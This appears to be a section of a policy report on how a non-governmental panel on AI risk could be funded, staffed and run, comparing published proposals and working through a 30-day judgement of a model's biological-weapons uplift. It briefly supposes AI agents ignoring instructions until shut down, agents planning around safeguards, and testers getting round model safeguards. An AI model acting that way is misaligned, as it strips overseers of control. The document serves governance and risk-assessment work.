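The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is too young for anyone to know whether it will last, and it works in a hostile political climate. Republicans in the US Congress have accused disinformation researchers of helping to censor conservatives. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began to cancel grants for research on misinformation and disinformation.

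The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known American groups in the field, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. Stanford denied that it was giving in to pressure and said the observatory's founding grants were running out. Both the pressure and the loss of funding may have mattered, since a group facing lawsuits and an investigation finds it harder to replace a grant.

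IPIE has some protection because it is a Swiss organisation and doesn't depend on American government money. But many of its researchers and funders are in the United States, and its grants have end dates. Ford's runs out in March 2027. A nervous funder can let its grant end without denouncing the panel or giving a reason.

A panel on AI risk could face the same treatment. If it criticised a company that a government saw as a national champion, the government might review the panel members' visas, university grants and tax status.

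### What the survivors share

IPFM has four features that probably helped it last.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) has a university host, which pays professors whether or not the panel's next grant arrives. Its core is small. IPFM's *Members* page lists six people at Princeton, including von Hippel and two of his successors, and the other members are spread around the world. The panel has a narrow product that a few people can update without starting again, and an outlet in the SIPRI Yearbook, whose editors need new figures every year. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the number of warheads, and the same chapter carries IPFM's estimates of the material that could go into them.

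Publishing through SIPRI gives the panel a deadline and a ready audience. SIPRI gets much of its money from the Swedish government, so the panel, though independent, relies partly on state funding to reach its readers.

One success can't prove that all four features are necessary or sufficient. The Stanford observatory also had a university host. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, lasted more than four decades without one, with steady funding from both a regulator and an industry. The International Panel on Chemical Pollution (IPCP) has existed since 2008 without a regular assessment, held together largely by its campaign for an official panel. That campaign has succeeded, so the IPCP now needs another reason to exist.

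The narrow product seems the most important feature for continuity, but it would be the hardest to copy for AI. Plutonium can be measured in the same unit every year, whereas METR has already had to replace test tasks that became too easy for the best models. An AI panel could run the old and new tests side by side for a while, as statisticians do when they revise a price index, but it would have to do this often.

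### Does government backing last longer?

The longest-running government-backed panels have lasted far longer than any run by private scientists. The UN's committee on atomic radiation has worked since 1955 and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since 1988. The IPCC has also kept some of its measures comparable, so readers can see how three decades of research narrowed its estimates. In 1990 it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and in 2021 it gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for essentially the same quantity.

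The record for AI is much shorter and less steady. The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models and write safety guidance. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still examines models for cyber and biological dangers, but it is now also meant to resist foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome for American companies. That autumn it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival.

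The organisation and much of its testing survived, but the questions it could ask changed, and so did the reasons a reader might have to doubt its answers. The British institute went through a milder change in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A private panel can also drop topics to please a funder, but it isn't obliged to do so after an election.

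The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis in its General Assembly resolution, but it relies heavily on voluntary donations, and all 40 members' terms end on the same day in February 2029. Unless the Assembly reappoints some of them, the panel will lose everyone who remembers how it reached its earlier judgements. IPFM, by contrast, replaced its leaders but kept most of its members.

The International AI Safety Report is the least secure of the official efforts, although its second edition was the more established product when it came out. The report began with a summit, and no treaty obliges Britain to commission a third edition. Planning for the second edition began a year before publication, so a similar edition for early 2027 would have needed work to start around March 2026. According to Kahl, Bengio's last documented term as chair ended about then. The report also narrowed its scope in 2026,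 so readers can no longer track bias or privacy across editions.

A government is therefore more likely than a foundation to keep an institution going for thirty years, but it isn't clearly more likely to keep the questions in an AI assessment the same for five years.

### If the decisive years are few

Long survival may not matter much for AI. If Christiano is right that the risk of takeover within three years is high, a panel with three years of funding has most of what it needs. Setting up a pension scheme or an endowment would take time away from the assessment. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the UN Panel's worry that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. That is a reason to publish now through a temporary organisation rather than wait for a permanent one.

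Short-term funding could suit work on advanced AI better than it suited work on nuclear weapons. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out that people have been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, so a deadline of five to ten years was unrealistic. Amir Pasic, the dean of a school of philanthropy, argues in the same article that big, concentrated bets make sense when an issue is urgent. Advanced AI is urgent, at least for people who expect it to become dangerous soon.

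But authority takes time to build. Nine years after IPFM's launch, co-chair Zia Mian told Physics Today that its estimates had become the ones the international community used most often. AI assessors may need less time. METR published its time-horizon measure in March 2025, and the UN Panel relied on it in July 2026. But METR was already well known, and a new panel without its reputation should expect to spend a good part of any three-year grant getting officials to read its work.

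Continuity matters even over three years. In that time, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold. A panel that published the same few judgements every quarter would produce twelve editions in three years, while IPFM's annual estimates take twelve years to reach that number. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. An assessor would have to revisit that question with each generation of models, and a year's gap could make it impossible to tell when the answer changed.

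Nobody knows which years will be decisive. A panel that spends all its money by 2029 will have chosen well if the danger peaks before then. If progress slows and the worst risks arrive in the late 2030s, its successors will have to rebuild the staff, contacts and trust, and they may not be able to reproduce the earlier measurements. The MacArthur Foundation also set a date by which its nuclear grants should produce results, and it left the field while arsenals were growing again, when its grantees thought their work was most needed.

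## How could a non-governmental panel on AI risk be designed?

There are several published proposals for a non-governmental panel on AI risk, but none is a finished plan. They mostly describe what a panel should study and say much less about who would choose its members or pay them. The right design also depends on the question. A large group of professors could review a year's evidence on loss of control. A small team that already had access to a new model would be better at judging it quickly, though even that team would struggle to answer within a month.

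### What people have proposed

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), published two weeks before the Bletchley summit, called for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They wanted computer scientists to lead the panel, rather than diplomats or political appointees. It would do no primary research and propose no policies, which they thought would keep it cheap and free of conflicts of interest. AI companies would report to it even before any law required them to, and where it couldn't get full access, it would collect public information.

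Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) added design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They would limit the panel to safety and security, and have it protect companies' intellectual property so that firms would be comfortable sharing details. This protection is not surprising, since two of the seven signatories, Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time. They also wanted the panel to help produce measurements where none existed, which is hard to reconcile with staying out of primary research. They left the hard parts, funding and governance, for further discussion, and it isn't clear whether governments would be members.

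Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis suggested in 2024 that two bodies should share the work. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Pouget and Dennis wanted a UN panel to involve policymakers, as the IPCC does, and to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks so that as many states as possible would take an interest. The International AI Safety Report would continue separately and focus on the risks of advanced AI. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* describes the same plan as a slow process for governments alongside a faster one for scientists. It lists the OECD, the network of government AI safety institutes and the International Science Council as possible hosts for the faster process, though none was an obvious choice.

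Governments have since adopted roughly this division, and Britain hosts the faster report. The International Science Council, the only non-governmental body of the three, succeeded the federation that commissioned the nuclear winter assessment of the 1980s. If Britain stopped supporting the Safety Report, the council could take it over, and most of the writers could probably stay.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, instead proposes using a conference that AI researchers already attend. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference and drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Writing before the UN Panel existed, he considered the Safety Report the best synthesis available but argued that nobody was working to form a consensus. He suggests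 that NeurIPS run three trials: a working group that meets all year and reports at the conference each December, a track for papers that try to settle disputed questions, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

Bommasani picks two modest topics to start with. The EU's AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art tests without defining them, so researchers could try to agree on which tests qualify. They could also try to agree on which measurements lawmakers should use to decide whether a law covers a model, such as the number of training operations, for which President Biden's order on AI set a threshold of 10^26. These are sensible choices because officials need the answers and the questions are mostly technical. It would be much harder to start with a question such as the chance of human extinction.

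Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked that the IPCC has many teams build separate models and one body compare the results. But they thought its search for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and they expected AI companies to apply similar pressure. They also wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to handle information that companies won't give to a regulator.

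Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA is a government agency and the aviation regulator funds the system, but pilots trust it because NASA can't punish them and removes their names before passing reports on. For AI, independence from the regulator may therefore matter more than independence from the state.

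*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) contains the most complete set of rules. Its panel would be a hybrid of governments and scientists. The UN General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and the committee would draft an annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text against the experts' wishes would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states.

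That would stop one or two governments from blocking a sentence. But if 27 governments wanted a change that contradicted the experts' evidence, the experts could not refuse it, as IPCC authors can. The UN Panel's scientists ended up with more control over their text than this proposal would have given them.

| Proposal | Who appoints | Who pays | Who reviews | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
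| IPAIS, by Suleyman and colleagues | Not specified | A stable source, not named | Not specified | The panel |
| Two bodies, by Pouget and Dennis | UN process for one, the host for the other | Depends on the host | Policymakers take part in the UN body | Each body separately |
| NeurIPS, by Bommasani | The conference | Not specified, but NeurIPS relies heavily on industry money | Researchers, through debates and surveys | The working group, at the conference |
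| Trusted third party, from the workshop by Jackson and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Technical bodies trusted with the details | General findings for everyone, details for a few |
| Hybrid, by Morse and colleagues | State council, from the Secretary-General's list | Not settled; the council advises on the budget | Industry and civil-society councils, then states | Working groups for early drafts, the state council for the annual report |

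*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI to build agreement among experts. The commission was one of four kinds of institution in the paper, alongside one that would set international standards.

### Four designs and the six tests

The proposals and the record of existing panels suggest four practical designs. The first is a standing scholarly panel like the fissile materials panel, with a small paid staff and members at universities. The second is a learned-society process, in which an organisation such as NeurIPS or the International Science Council would convene its own members. The third is a small measuring group that would test models under contracts with developers, as METR does. The fourth is a private panel with a legal right to companies' information. No country has given an AI panel this right, and the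 nearest equivalent is the EU rule that lets approved researchers request data from social media platforms. Such a panel would remain non-governmental only if any group meeting published conditions could claim the right and no ministry chose the panel's experts.

| Test | Standing scholarly panel | Learned-society process | Measuring group with contracts | Panel with a legal right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
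| Speed | Months | Up to a year, except for surveys | Days or weeks on a narrow question | Weeks, unless the company objects |
| Candour | Good, if members publish separate views | Moderate, because thousands of members must accept it | Good, minus what the company may remove | Good, minus what the law keeps secret |
| Funder influence | A few foundations | Conference sponsors, many of them AI companies | Foundations, plus free computing from developers | Depends on who pays for staff |
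| Secret information | Little | Little | A lot, from companies that agree | A lot, within one jurisdiction |
| Policy uptake | Mostly through official reports | Best on technical standards | Good with companies and regulators | Probably the best |
| Durability | Until the grants end | Good, since the society exists anyway | Until the grants or the access end | Until legislators repeal the right |

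Readers could fairly dispute several of these judgements. The learned-society process looks weak mainly because the question here is catastrophic risk. It might be the best of the four for agreeing on which tests to trust. A founder could also combine designs, for example by having a scholarly panel interpret the results of two or three measuring groups.

### Thirty days to judge a biological risk

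Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March, and a panel has until 31 March to judge whether it materially raises the risk of a biological attack. The panel first has to decide what "materially" means. A rough way to write the added risk is

added attacks per year = *n* × (*q* − *p*)

where *n* is the number of groups that try each year, *p* is the chance that each succeeds without the model, and *q* is its chance with the model. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the model triples it, then ten groups would produce 0.003 expected attacks a year instead of 0.001. With a hundred groups the figure would rise from 0.01 to 0.03. Testing the model can tell the panel something about how *q* compares with *p*, but nothing about *n*.

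The panel must also choose what to compare the model with. If it compares each release only with the one before, it could judge ten successive 15% increases in the chance of success to be immaterial, though together they would quadruple that chance. It should therefore also compare every model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with an ordinary search engine.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Available in 30 days? | What the panel could publish |
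|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on biology tests | The company; outsiders can run some tests themselves | Yes | The scores, but not the most sensitive questions |
| Answers from a version that doesn't refuse | The company | Only if the company has agreed in advance | A general judgement of how useful the answers were |
| Ways around the safeguards | The company, government institutes, outside testers | Partly | Whether testers succeeded, after the company has fixed the problem |
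| A trial of what beginners can do with the model | Whoever ran it, often the company | Only if it began before the release | The difference between the groups, but not which obstacles the model removed |
| Who is trying to make such weapons | Intelligence agencies | Not for a private panel | Whatever the agencies have released |

The test scores come first and may settle an easy case. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is very different from helping a beginner make a weapon. So the panel could clear a weak model by about 10 March, but the strongest models probably do too well on such tests to be cleared this way.

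Righetti's example of convincing evidence is a randomised trial. Some beginners get the model and others don't, and researchers compare how many in each group complete the work. In practice, they would have to use harmless stand-in tasks. If 10% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, or about 60 in each group for a rise to 30%. Recruiting participants, getting ethical approval and finding laboratory space would take up March before any laboratory work began. A panel could save some of that time by having volunteers, tasks and approval ready before the release.

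Studies of single steps are quicker but easy to misread. If a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each of a project's four steps, and a model raises each chance to 70%, a study of one step would show a modest improvement, but the chance of finishing all four would rise from about 6% to 24%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so the true chance of finishing could be quite different, and they found no good way to account for this.

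Publishing even a bare verdict that a model helps with biological weapons lets attackers know which model to use. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the panel can warn the company privately, give it a fixed number of days to respond, and then publish. If people can download the model, nobody can recall the copies, so the panel would have to consider withholding more. The workshop participants favoured releasing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who discloses a danger in good faith before a fix exists, since a panel that fears a lawsuit may keep quiet. Two or three outside reviewers with access to the confidential findings could at least confirm that the public summary matched them.

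On 31 March, the standing scholarly panel would have public scores, the company's own safety document and perhaps some news reports. It could explain how strong that evidence was. It would usually have to say that it couldn't answer the main question, and it should print that on the first page, along with the company's name and what the company declined to share.

The learned society would do worse in March because its next conference might be nine months away, and thousands of researchers can't discuss a weapons recipe in an open session. It would have been more useful a year earlier, when researchers could have agreed on a biosecurity test and on what score would count as material. Someone else could then have applied their rule quickly. Bommasani mentions the lack of an agreed biosecurity test as the kind of gap a consensus process could expose.

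The measuring group has the best chance, provided that its contract gave it the unfiltered model before 1 March. Its weak point is the company's right to remove sensitive passages. Many such removals would be justified in biology, so readers would find it hard to notice the ones that only protect the company. A group of software specialists might also have no virologist, and it would have nothing to report about a developer that refused to sign a contract.

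A legal right to information would deal with a developer's refusal, but perhaps not in time for the panel's deadline. If developers had 15 days to object, as platforms do under the EU's social media rules, that would use up half of the panel's month. A foreign developer might ignore the request altogether. The right also wouldn't help if nobody had run the trial whose results the panel needed.

Scholefield and colleagues also cite the view of Merlin Stein and others that public auditors with security clearances should handle tests of this kind, while private auditors should handle routine, lower-stakes tests. That is probably right for the technical work on biology. Officials could still give a private panel a short summary of their result, and the panel could say publicly if officials refused. A reasonable aim for day 30 would be a provisional range from the measuring group, a note on what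 was missing, and a date for the full trial.

### Choosing the experts

The founders of a private panel could avoid filling it with people they already know by publishing an open call and asking science academies on several continents to form a selection committee. Committee members would be barred from serving on the panel. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment as one way to reduce conflicts of interest among evaluators. The committee could similarly fill some seats by lot from everyone who qualified. The founders would still write the qualifying rules, but they could not choose the members themselves.

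Excluding industry would rule out many AI experts. More than 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, while under 20% stayed in academia, down from about 42% in 2011, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*. Morse and colleagues propose a fairly good solution. They would keep current employees and well-paid consultants of AI companies off the committee that drafts the main report, but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. Former employees could serve on either. A private panel could adopt this rule unchanged.

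### Recording disagreement

IPCC authors seek agreement through debate rather than voting, and use standard terms for likelihood where they remain uncertain. Bommasani admires this approach but reports the criticism that groups that need consensus tend to focus on the expected outcome, for which they can agree on a number, and neglect extreme ones. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel on catastrophic risk has more reason than most panels to avoid a consensus rule.

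A panel could use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates privately, see one another's reasons and then estimate again. If the panel published both rounds, readers could see how far the members moved, but not whether they moved because of good arguments or social pressure. Morse and colleagues want their expert committee to include "all credible positions", but a majority would probably decide which positions were credible. It would be safer to let any two members add a signed page of dissent, although the panel would have to accept that a company's lawyers would certainly quote it.

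### Countries outside the leading AI powers

A Kenyan epidemiologist on a private panel could raise questions that an American panel might not think to ask. In the biological example, she might ask how long an outbreak would spread before a clinic without a sequencing laboratory noticed it, or whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili. She could not speak for Kenya's government, and the panel should not claim that she does.

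Morse and colleagues would reserve three or four council seats for the states of each region. A private panel could similarly reserve seats for experts nominated by regional academies. It would need to pay members for their time, because unpaid work favours professors at rich universities. Meetings in the United States or Europe also exclude people who can't get visas. Bommasani concedes that this happens at NeurIPS and suggests that people take part online.

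None of this would give governments a stake in the result, and Oweke warns that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy. A private panel could invite every government to comment on its drafts and publish each comment beside the authors' reply. This would let governments be heard without giving them a veto. Many would not comment, especially small ones with no AI specialists, so the panel should also offer to brief them.

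### The case against another body

A new panel would duplicate a good deal of existing work. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to between May and July. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the attack ended. The brief names OpenAI in its title and also reviews safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. A non-governmental panel that took three months to write something similar would add very little.

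The overlap isn't complete, because neither official body has promised to give a judgement within 30 days of a release or to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A new panel could justify itself by doing both and leaving the annual survey of the field to others.

The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. The workshop participants said that people who understand both a field such as biology and how AI is developing are rarer than specialists in either. The same people already appear repeatedly in this work. Bommasani helped to write the Safety Report, Bengio co-wrote the proposal for the Commission on Frontier AI, and Robert Trager worked on both that proposal and the Oxford hybrid. If 40 such people each gave a new panel one day a week, it would take the equivalent of eight full-time experts away from other work, including testing models. A panel of eight or ten members with a good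 staff would take less time from that work.

Separate bodies may also reach conflicting conclusions, and a company or minister could then quote whichever was more convenient. Bommasani thinks parallel efforts are usually healthy in research but may be harmful when the aim is consensus, because they split it. Jackson and colleagues see more value in disagreement. When risk models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can trust those answers more, and when the answers differ, the difference shows which assumption matters. Two models may also give different estimates of a danger's size but identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most.

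Readers need to be able to tell whether a non-governmental panel disagrees with the official bodies about evidence or about definitions. The two official bodies already define loss of control differently. In the UN Panel's brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A group of agents that ignored instructions for a week before engineers shut them down might meet the UN definition but not the Safety Report's. A third definition would add to the confusion, so the new panel should adopt one of the existing two. When it disagrees with an official conclusion, it should publish a page explaining exactly where the two differ.
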